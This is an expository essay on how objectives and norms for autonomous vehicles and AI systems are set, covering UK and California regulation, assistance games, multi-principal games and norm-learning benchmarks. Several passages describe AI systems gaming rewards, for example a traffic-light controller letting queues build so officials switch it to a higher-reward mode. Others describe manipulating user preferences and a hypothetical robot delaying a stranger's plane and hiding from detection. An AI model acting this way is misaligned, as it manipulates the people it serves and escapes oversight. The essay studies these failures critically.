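- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

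All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended that the transport secretary publish a standard. The previous government then proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

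After Parliament put the phrase into law, the government paid for research on what the public thought it meant. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three with drivers and three with non-drivers. Participants questioned experts, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them. The share who called the standard a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, mostly because fewer people were unsure.

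This large change came only once participants understood that a careful and competent driver was better than an average one, as the organisers had shown them on a graph. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may have won more support than the phrase "careful and competent" alone would have. Some participants ended up less satisfied. One driver from Stirling counted "15 different opinions about what it means" and wanted a definition. Among non-drivers in Leicester, nobody thought that most human drivers were careful and competent.

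In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles. They require vehicles to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others at greater risk. Vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so a developer could not justify more danger to cyclists by a larger benefit to passengers. If a developer uses data from human drivers, the principles settle in advance whose behaviour counts as evidence, because those drivers must be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow the rules.

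Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined because small trials will not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise it. The department also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent". Companies had argued that nobody could define or measure a higher standard, and a draft international regulation uses wording similar to "careful and competent".

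Britain is therefore setting its objective before large-scale deployment, but in words that an engineer can't use directly as a reward function. Somebody still has to decide how many centimetres of clearance are "considerate". The transport secretary makes the final choice, after hearing from companies, local authorities and the public. The workshops are the nearest thing to deliberation in any of these cases, but participants helped interpret a phrase that Parliament had already chosen, and could not decide there whether they wanted the cars in their town.

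The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' trade body, reported that the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no service had used the scheme by early September, because the first cars carried a human driver and ran under ordinary private hire licences.

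Londoners are still arguing about who should issue these permits. The national government does so now, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. In the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), elected members urged the government to give the city full power over permits. They wanted the authority to consider bus delays, congestion, wheelchair access and drivers' jobs as well as crashes. A car could meet all ten safety principles and still delay buses, so the members were asking for a wider objective as well as more local control.

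### California's permits

California let companies deploy earlier and has tightened its rules since. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials. That October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit.

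The California DMV adopted much broader rules on 28 April 2026, after a period of public comment. Under the rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars, and must submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Police can now issue a formal notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed or area without suspending it. The passenger-service requirements did not change, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

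Most of these rules enforce existing driving standards, but one creates a new standard. Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic order to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Nobody could have learned this rule from recordings of human drivers, who have never been able to receive such an order. Legislators and officials wrote it because a new kind of vehicle made it possible, and Gilbert's argument is strongest in cases like this.

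The DMV soon used its power to impose narrower limits. It barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and the DMV said such incursions kept recurring despite earlier corrections. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The company said nobody was hurt near the construction site and that it was working with the state to resume service.

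The order covered only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that the company had stopped freeway rides in California.

The DMV used evidence from the road to correct the company's operations after deployment. But the standard for how a car should behave at a closed construction area was already clear, and the cars failed to meet it. More consultation beforehand would probably not have helped, though better testing might have.

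### School buses and rolling stops

The same is true of Waymo's recall over school buses. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, had already opened an investigation. In December the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

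Lawmakers required cars to stop for children getting off a bus long before any driverless car reached Austin, and hardly anybody disputes the rule. The company's engineers still had trouble making its cars follow it reliably. They corrected the software on the basis of incidents that other people had recorded, but the district reported further violations after the update. Implementing a norm can be hard even when people agree on it.

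In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars over a feature that worked as its designers intended. A test version of the company's driver-assistance software included a setting that let the car roll through a four-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only on roads with speed limits of 30 or less and only if the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, though the law requires a full stop. After meeting with the federal regulator, Tesla issued the recall and removed the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

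A system trained to imitate drivers would probably have learned to roll through stop signs too. Tesla's conditions ruled out a rolling stop only when the car had detected someone whom a full stop protects, but a full stop also gives a driver or a camera more time to notice someone it has missed. A setting in tens of thousands of cars also comes closer to a new rule than one driver's lapse does.

Tesla chose the objective before deployment, apparently based on common practice, and the regulator later had it changed based on existing law. Neither asked the people who cross at those junctions. The regulator didn't need to, since its job was to deal with a safety defect and legislators had already decided what drivers must do at a stop sign. It is for those legislators to decide whether a car that can look in every direction at once should have to stop completely at an empty junction. Some rural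 drivers in the British workshops worried that rigid obedience to the rules would frustrate the people driving behind, but under Britain's draft principles the car must still obey them for now.

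## Does learning the objective under uncertainty answer the argument?

Tesla's engineers decided in advance that a rolling stop was acceptable. Researchers in *value learning*, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback, would rather build a machine that is never quite sure of its objective. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes three principles for such machines:

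1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

This is a serious reply to Gilbert, because a designer who follows these principles no longer fixes the content of the objective in advance.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a mathematical game, now usually called an *assistance game*. The paper aimed to fix two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for that person. And someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is kept.

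The game has two players, a human and a robot, who can see each other's actions. The human knows the reward function, which depends on a number (or list of numbers) called θ. The robot doesn't know θ and starts with a probability for each value θ might have. Both players receive the human's reward, so the robot gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

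| The human makes | Worth | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | The human prefers staples, perhaps strongly | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | The human values both about equally | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human does better by giving up 0.02 to send a clearer message. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned a better policy from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that earned the most reward at the time.

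### When to ask about a short cut

The same reasoning explains why the machine defers to people. In an invented example, a self-driving taxi can take a short cut through a residential street or stay on the main road. The main road is worth 0 to the passenger. The taxi assigns a 60% probability to the short cut being worth +4, because the passenger is in a hurry, and a 40% probability to it being worth −8, because speed bumps make the passenger ill. Asking causes annoyance worth −0.5, and the passenger answers truthfully.

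| Choice | If the short cut is worth +4 | If it is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short cut at once | 4 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Stay on the main road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.9 |

A taxi that was certain of its objective would have no reason to ask, but this one asks as long as the probability of +4 is between 12.5% and 93.75%. Its uncertainty also makes it useful to let a passenger overrule it, because an objection is evidence about what the passenger wants.

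Uncertainty alone doesn't produce this behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the robot can't learn anything more, its best policy is to act as if θ had its average value. If the passenger is asleep, the taxi scores the short cut at −0.8 and takes the main road, as it would with a fixed reward of −0.8.

The designer also chooses the set of possible values for θ before the game starts, and no evidence can lead the robot to a value outside that set. If the values in the taxi's set differ only in how the passenger feels about speed bumps, the taxi cannot learn that the people on the street object to taxis, however many passengers it asks.

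### A passenger and a resident

Now suppose the taxi has learned with certainty that the short cut is worth +4 to the passenger and −5 to a resident of the street, both measured against the main road. If the passenger's weight is *w* and the resident's is 1 − *w*, the short cut is worth 4*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 9*w* − 5, so it is the right choice only if *w* is greater than 5/9. With equal weights, the taxi should stay on the main road.

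The taxi has complete data on both people's preferences but still can't choose, because the data don't determine the weight *w*. A value-learning researcher could treat *w* as another unknown and give it a probability distribution. That would be reasonable if the city had already taken a position, for instance by banning through traffic on similar streets, because the taxi could learn from the ban. But if nobody has taken a position, the taxi has nothing to learn from. It could ask the passenger and the resident what *w* should be, but they would probably disagree about that too.

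The numbers are also comparable only if one unit means the same to both people. If the resident's values should all be doubled, so that −5 becomes −10, the passenger's weight would now have to exceed 5/7. We couldn't detect this error from choices the resident makes alone, because doubling all of someone's values doesn't change which option they prefer. Russell is fairly optimistic about this old problem. He suspects that people's scales don't differ by very large factors, and that machines could learn about them from observation and neuroscience. That would help when one person gains a lot and another loses a little, but here a 25% error in the passenger's scale is enough to produce a tie.

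In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call these two problems *direct alignment* and *social alignment*. A directly aligned system pursues the goals of its operator, and a socially aligned system takes account of everyone it affects. Asking the passenger helps with direct alignment. They think social alignment will generally require outside intervention, both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new ones for AI systems.

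### Gilbert on teaching a car

Gilbert knew this work well. Russell's research centre at Berkeley supported Gilbert's dissertation, and Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of the assistance game, was on the committee. Gilbert calls the paper "profound" for treating deliberation as a coordination problem between a human teacher and a robot pupil, and compares it to a Platonic dialogue in which the robot is Socrates and the human is trying to define what they are doing. To teach a robot to make coffee, you have to work out which parts of the activity matter to you, and you may never have put that into words.

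This praise is a little generous. In the mathematical game, the human knows θ before the first move and θ never changes, so teaching can reveal the aim but not change it. According to Gilbert, people may revise the aim as they deliberate. The designer may well do that while deciding how to set up the game, but that is outside the game.

Gilbert's objection starts with a driver who teaches a privately owned car to cruise on the highway, pass through a four-way stop, merge and get round cyclists. If every lesson succeeds and nobody gets hurt, the car has learned what driving is worth to one person. But roads are public. Everyone pays to repair a pothole, whoever drives over it, and the width of a pavement reflects a city's decisions about who should have access to what. Gilbert argues that the value of such a shared space isn't the sum of what individuals get out of it.

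Gilbert thinks it would not help either if a company's planners taught a whole fleet at once and a city certified what they taught. The planners would still be treating the road as a resource to use efficiently, but Houston might want fewer cars downtown, or Chicago might want a fleet that connects its wealthy suburbs with the South Side.

Part of this objection is too strong. Gilbert says playing the game on real roads would require a vast new communications network, but a car can learn a good deal about its owner's wishes with the sensors it already has. People can also have preferences about public things. A resident may want the street to stay open to everyone even if it slows their own journeys, and Russell's first principle covers that wish as much as a wish for coffee. Russell even gives some weight to people's attachment to moral rules, because people are unhappy when someone breaks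 those rules.

The part of the argument about whose teaching should count is much harder to answer. An owner who teaches a car to merge also decides how it will treat the driver it merges in front of. The obvious fix is to add that driver to the game as a second teacher, but then the car needs a rule for what to do when its teachers disagree.

### Russell on many people

Russell accepts that the one-person game is only a beginning. He thinks the difficulty lies in making trade-offs between people, and he says that work on this and related complications "has barely started". He doesn't consider the variety of human values a problem in itself, since a machine could in principle learn a separate model of each of the world's eight billion people. CHAI (2020), a progress report from his research centre, likewise describes the one-person game as a model that treats the human race as a single whole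 and its machines as another.

Making a robot loyal only to its owner wouldn't protect other people. Russell imagines a robot called Robbie, whose owner, Harriet, has arranged to meet the UN secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary. Robbie resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Holding Harriet liable for the damage wouldn't stop this, because Robbie would then have a reason to avoid detection. A taxi loyal to its passenger would take the short cut every time, because the passenger gains 4 and the taxi ignores the effect on the resident.

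As an alternative, Russell explores a robot that serves everyone. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone acting for a whole population must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should use equal weights. This gives the taxi an answer, but one based on a moral argument about impartiality rather than on anything the taxi has observed.

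The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the future. If they don't, each person's weight has to change over time according to how accurate their predictions are. Suppose the passenger expects the short cut to be harmless and the resident expects a crash within a year. Both would accept a plan that later gives more say to whoever turns out to be right, because each expects to be that person. But it is not clear that the resident should lose influence over the street for having been too pessimistic.

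Equal weights cause a different problem. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks Robbie needs some extra loyalty to Harriet, "perhaps an amount related to the amount Harriet paid for Robbie". In the taxi case, this would mean that the fare helps to determine *w*. Some people would find that natural and others outrageous, and observing more passengers would not settle their disagreement.

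Russell makes one more exception. Some people want others to suffer, and he follows Harsanyi in thinking that a machine should give such wishes no weight. He describes this as a cautious thumb on the scales of justice. The rule is sensible, but it is a norm that designers would choose in advance.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied the game with several humans, or principals, who each have a private reward function. The robot watches what they do, estimates what each wants, and then maximises a combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the minimum. The designer supplies the formula for combining the rewards, so the robot can be uncertain about each person's reward but not about the formula.

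Even with an agreed formula, people have a reason to mislead the robot, unlike in the one-person game, where the human and the robot share the same objective. Suppose the taxi adds up the values that people report. If the passenger and the resident are honest, the total is 4 − 5 = −1, and the taxi takes the main road. If the passenger claims +6, the total is +1, and the taxi takes the short cut. The resident can respond by claiming −7. A vote among everyone affected would remove this incentive when there are only two routes, but it would ignore how strongly each person feels.

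Fickinger and colleagues used Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting to show that the problem is general. Suppose people care much more about what the robot will do later than about what happens while they are teaching it. Then a procedure that doesn't use chance can guarantee each person a best strategy, whatever the others do, only if it allows just two possible results or lets one person decide.

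They also built a simulation in which two people each show a robot one route across a grid, and the robot learns a single reward function from both routes. The second person cares about two features of the grid. When the first person cares only about one of those features, the second does best by showing the route they prefer. When the first cares only about a third feature, the second does better by showing a misleading route.

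A partial remedy is to have people first control the system themselves and live with the results, so that anyone who fakes a preference has to put up with something they don't want. The longer this period is relative to the robot's time in charge, the less people gain by lying. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a "collegial" procedure of this sort, in which people first do some work for their own benefit and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Under this procedure, honesty is everyone's best strategy, no one person decides the result, and more than two results are possible.

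This is real progress on getting honest information, but it doesn't settle how much weight each person's preferences should get. The designers choose to sum the payoffs. In one model, Fickinger and colleagues also assume that each person's values for all the options add up to 1, so someone who hardly minds how the traffic flows counts for as much as someone who can't sleep because of it. The designers might choose a formula by a vote, or avoid weights by giving the taxi the norms that go with its role, but either way they need something besides a better estimate of what people want.

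### Preferences the system can change

In the games described so far, preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Russell and Dragan co-wrote the paper, so this is criticism from within value learning. In its model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, which can change at every step, partly because of what the system does.

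Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At present Bob rates being shown them at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later showing at +100. Over three steps, showing them every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each given at the time, will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar incentive, because their reward is usually a measure of the user's engagement at the time, such as clicks.

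They compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the result:

| Objective | Who judges | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change people for the worse |
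| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Can still favour influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
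| ParetoUD | Every version, and none may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Each objective that Carroll and colleagues compared either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. They assumed that the system knows every version of the person and exactly how its actions would change the person. More learning can't solve a problem that remains under full knowledge, so this is strong evidence that uncertainty is only part of the difficulty.

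They also point out that the same mathematics can describe good influence. Cycling lessons for someone afraid of traffic could have the same numbers as the conspiracy theories, since the person might hate the first lesson and enjoy all the later ones. Most people would approve of the lessons and object to the conspiracy theories, but a system given only the numbers can't distinguish between them.

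The American car industry's campaign against jaywalking is a similar case. A company that had to satisfy the public of 1930 would have had every reason to fund the campaign, whereas satisfying the public of 1915 would have meant keeping cars at ten miles per hour. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the changing preferences of a whole society, but they studied one person at a time, in deliberately simple examples. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

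### Limits on influence

Russell suggests that machines should learn people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how their preferences may change. Someone may be happy to change their mind after travelling, thinking alone, or joining a community that explores many moral traditions, but unhappy to have it changed by a machine designed to maximize clicks. Exploring moral traditions together sounds a lot like deliberation, and Russell wants machines to respect such processes, so on this point he and Gilbert are closer than their disagreement about Aristotle suggests.

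*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) provides some evidence about these meta-preferences. It reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence its users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. But a company can hardly run a transport system without affecting what people want from their streets, so it also needs to know how much influence is too much.

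*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a numerical limit on how much a system may influence people's preferences. Engineers would compare the preferences expected under the system with those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They would cap both the change in any single step and the total change. Suppose that without the fleet, 70% of a street's residents would want it quiet, and with the fleet, 55% would. If the measure is the difference between these shares and the cap is 10 points, the 15-point difference means the fleet has had too much influence.

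A cap like this could catch a large shift that nobody intended. It separates good influence from bad more crudely, since a company that publishes accurate crash figures might move opinion by 15 points, while one that runs a misleading campaign might move it by 5. Someone also has to choose the caps, the baseline and the measure, and the paper accepts that the right baseline depends on cultural context.

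*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts less weight on how far preferences move. It argues that satisfying a preference an AI system induced is not the same as helping a person flourish. It says people should also have real options, be able to refuse, remain able to revise their aims, and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices. This last condition is close to what Gilbert wants from developers.

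### What the reply concedes and what it keeps

Value-learning researchers accept Gilbert's point about content. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it is best not to put a specific purpose into a machine, but to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". They still express the objective as a single number and assume that there is a right purpose to converge to. That assumption is usually harmless in a case with one passenger and one short cut. Russell compares such cases to durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. You may not know whether you will like it, but there is an answer, and you can find out by trying it.

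The question of whether a street should carry through traffic may have no answer until the people concerned have worked one out. The designer of an assistance game must also make the procedural decisions that other ways of learning a reward require, including whose wishes count and how to combine them. If preferences can change, the designer must also decide whether to go by a person's earlier or later ones.

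The reply can give an agent a reason to wait while people negotiate a norm, which Gilbert should want. Suppose a council is still debating the street when the taxi arrives. A taxi with a fixed reward has no reason to wait for the council's decision, but one that is uncertain about its reward does, if its designer has programmed it to treat that decision as evidence. It can stay on the main road in the meantime, though this leaves a passenger in a hurry worse off by 4.

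## Can machines follow norms that keep changing?

A taxi that waits for the council's decision about one street still has to drive through thousands of situations that no council will discuss. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, accept that nobody can write down the right behaviour for all of these situations and that people still disagree about some of it. They reply to Gilbert that the machine should follow the norms of the place where it operates, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. It would also follow norms that change after it arrives.

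### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A *complete* contract would say what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long known that people can rarely write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane wipes out the crop.

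Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which also apply to rewards. People can't foresee everything, and thinking through unlikely cases can take more effort than it is worth. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them, as are rewards that no known method can train a system on. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. For example, a city has good reason to leave gaps in its rules if it licenses driverless cars before anyone knows how pedestrians will react to them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete reward would have to score every possible output for every possible input.

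A designer may therefore do better by giving less reward for the parts of a job that are easy to measure. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of what the tests don't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that it is fairly easy to reward a car for a fast trip without speeding or crashes, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each second it saves, and pushing in at a merge saves 4 seconds. Its software deducts 10 points for forcing another driver to brake but detects only one case in five, so the expected deduction is 2 points and the car pushes in. If the designer cuts the reward for speed to 0.4 points a second, pushing in gains only 1.6 points, so the car waits. Raising the deduction would also work here, but an unreliable detector also gives false alarms, and the car would then lose more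 points for each one.

Economists' other standard remedy is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the worker cares about the whole business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a photo-tagging system should also earn reward for the size of the social network, its advertising revenue and its press coverage. Google's software once tagged black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. Such a reward would discourage offences that cost the company money, but not leaving a street without taxi service, since the residents' complaints may cost the company nothing.

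Their main proposal comes from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person whose contract pays her for each box walks around the vase, because she knows that her employer or a court would hold her responsible for breaking it, or that she would feel guilty. Her contract has *implied terms*, which the surrounding society supplies.

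Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming all those terms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the vase is sacred to the patients, who may then care more about it than about the equipment. So they want a robot that can read and predict a community's response, "whatever its content", and count a predicted judgement of wrongdoing as a loss. They regard this as a different research programme from learning preferences, because norms emerge from many people interacting. For example, a driver may "prefer" to let others merge only because she expects them to honk if she doesn't.

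### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that whether a single reward is good enough depends on the system's scope. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, so a reward function can represent what they want. If the system also works only on that task and stops when it finishes, a badly chosen reward does limited damage.

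They count self-driving cars among the systems with local scope. Each car's computation is local, but a fleet that sets the pace of highway traffic or takes all the riders from a bus route has effects well beyond any single trip. They also propose that a system should follow the normative standards of its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. This proposal suits the fleet better. Their examples are assistants that avoid harmful language and cars that follow the rules of the road.

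The paper argues that developers already do something like this, although they describe it differently. The raters who help train a chatbot usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not which answer would improve their own lives, so their choices are evidence about a standard for assistants. On this account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants, doesn't pretend that one option is best when the choice is hard, and refuses to harm other people directly. Russell's robot Robbie, which delayed a stranger's plane for its owner's sake, would fail that standard, and this is clear without weighing the owner's anniversary against the stranger's evening.

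A role standard could also settle whether the taxi may take the short cut. If the rule is that taxis use residential streets only to pick up or drop off, the taxi doesn't need separate weights for the passenger and the resident. But the rule favours the resident, so people would dispute the rule instead of the weights. This is still an improvement, because residents can argue about a rule in a public meeting more easily than about a weight.

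### When the score depends on the setting

A designer might keep the single number but let it vary with context, using a reward R(s, c), where s is the state and c is the context, such as a user's instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show why this is risky in a system that operates across many contexts. If the system maximises the sum of R(s, c) over time, it gains by moving into contexts where high rewards are easy to get.

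Suppose an AI system runs a town's traffic lights for ten hours, and officials can set it to "quiet" or "flow". It can earn at most 4 points an hour in quiet mode and 7 in flow mode. If it does its job in quiet mode the whole time, it earns 40 points. If it instead lets queues build up during the first hour, it earns only 2 points for that hour, but the officials switch it to flow and its total rises to 2 + 9 × 7 = 65. The system therefore has an incentive to make the officials switch modes, even though they believe the choice was their own.

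The paper's remedy is to make the system's preferences complete within each schedule of contexts and incomplete between schedules. The system would rank two days that both stay in quiet mode, but would have no preference between a quiet day worth 40 and a switched day worth 65. Incomplete preferences, which caused problems for the planner choosing between a quiet street and a bus, are useful here.

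Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. They also claim only that such a system would have no reliable tendency to manipulate its context, which is a weaker claim than saying it would tend to leave the context alone. The traffic system could still let queues build up by mistake and change the officials' minds. Designers could instead rescale the rewards so that both modes are equally rewarding, but they would have to know the best achievable score in each mode and keep those figures up to date.

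### How punishment holds a norm in place

To follow a community's norms, a machine has to find out what they are. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a theory of what it should look for, and *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) turns that theory into a design for AI agents. In this theory, a norm lasts because third parties, as well as victims, punish people who break it. Punishment, or *sanctioning*, can be as mild as criticism. For it to work, people have to punish the same things, so a group needs a *classification institution* that sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable. This can be a court, a chief, a group of elders or just a shared understanding.

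Suppose a lane is closed ahead, and a driver can pass the queue and merge at the front, which saves time worth 4 points. Ten other drivers are close enough to honk, and each honk subtracts half a point. If all ten would honk because they consider this queue-jumping, the driver would lose 5 points by merging at the front, so he stays in line. If only six would honk, he would lose 3 points, so he goes to the front. A highway authority can change the outcome with a sign telling drivers to use both lanes, because the people who used to honk now know that others will not join them.

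Either practice could be stable, like driving on the left or the right, and the sign selects one. Sarkar and colleagues therefore treat norms as a problem of choosing among many possible equilibria. A recognised institution also lets people change what they punish all at once, as Swedish drivers did when they switched sides of the road.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated orchard, where language-model agents harvested fruit alongside programmed agents. Institutions in the orchard announced which harvesting was acceptable, but the group did not follow all of them. Some agents had a "normative module" for learning which institution the others obeyed. They identified that institution faster than agents without the module and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody obeyed.

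### Newcomers who have to work out the rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it removes the announcements. It measures *normative competence*, which co-author Hadfield has described as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. An AI agent enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing store, where six to ten agents in all follow a hidden norm. A red X appears for one step on any agent that breaks it. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door, so that the newcomer can't rely on what it learned in training.

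The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then freeze its belief about the norm and give it new tasks, which it passes only by finishing without a single violation. Across 50 norms, on layouts the newcomer had already seen, the results were:

| Newcomer | Tasks finished with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
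| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm (25 norms) | 88.0% |

The human score is based on the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well they usually do. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's performance when it was told the norm with its performance when it wasn't is more useful. The model could follow most norms once it knew them, but it often failed to work them out.

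The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a rule that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed others break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but continued to follow it until it was itself punished. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. On the road, a car that learns only from its own violations has to wrong someone before it can learn a norm.

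Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still hardly learned from other agents' behaviour. Larger or newer models may well do better, and nothing in the experiment suggests that models can't learn this skill.

But even a perfect score would not answer Gilbert's main question. Each simulated community has one norm, which exists before the newcomer arrives and never changes, so the newcomer faces normative uncertainty but not normative indeterminacy. Li and colleagues list fixed norms, immediate public sanctions and scripted neighbours among the test's limitations.

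### Is this only more data?

A machine that tracks sanctions is still collecting data, and Gilbert's first claim was that data and computation can't produce consensus by themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield can reply that the machine doesn't have to produce consensus, because people negotiate the norms, in court or by honking at each other, and the machine keeps track of the result. This is a good answer for much of ordinary driving. When drivers in a city start letting buses pull out first, a car that detects the change will do better than one whose reward was set the year before.

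The answer is weaker when people have not yet settled on a norm for the machine to track. In Gilbert's city, where cars always stop, the first reactions to pedestrians would come from people used to human drivers. A car that treated those reactions as the norm would settle what the norm should be before anyone had discussed it.

It is also weaker when machines are numerous enough to change what they measure. Li and colleagues expect a competent newcomer to help enforce norms as well as obey them. Suppose 55 of 100 road users honk at cyclists who ride in the middle of the lane, and 45 think the cyclists are right. A company adds 50 cars that follow the majority and honk too. Now 105 of 150 road users honk, or 70%, so the next newcomer finds a much clearer norm than before, even though no person has changed their mind.

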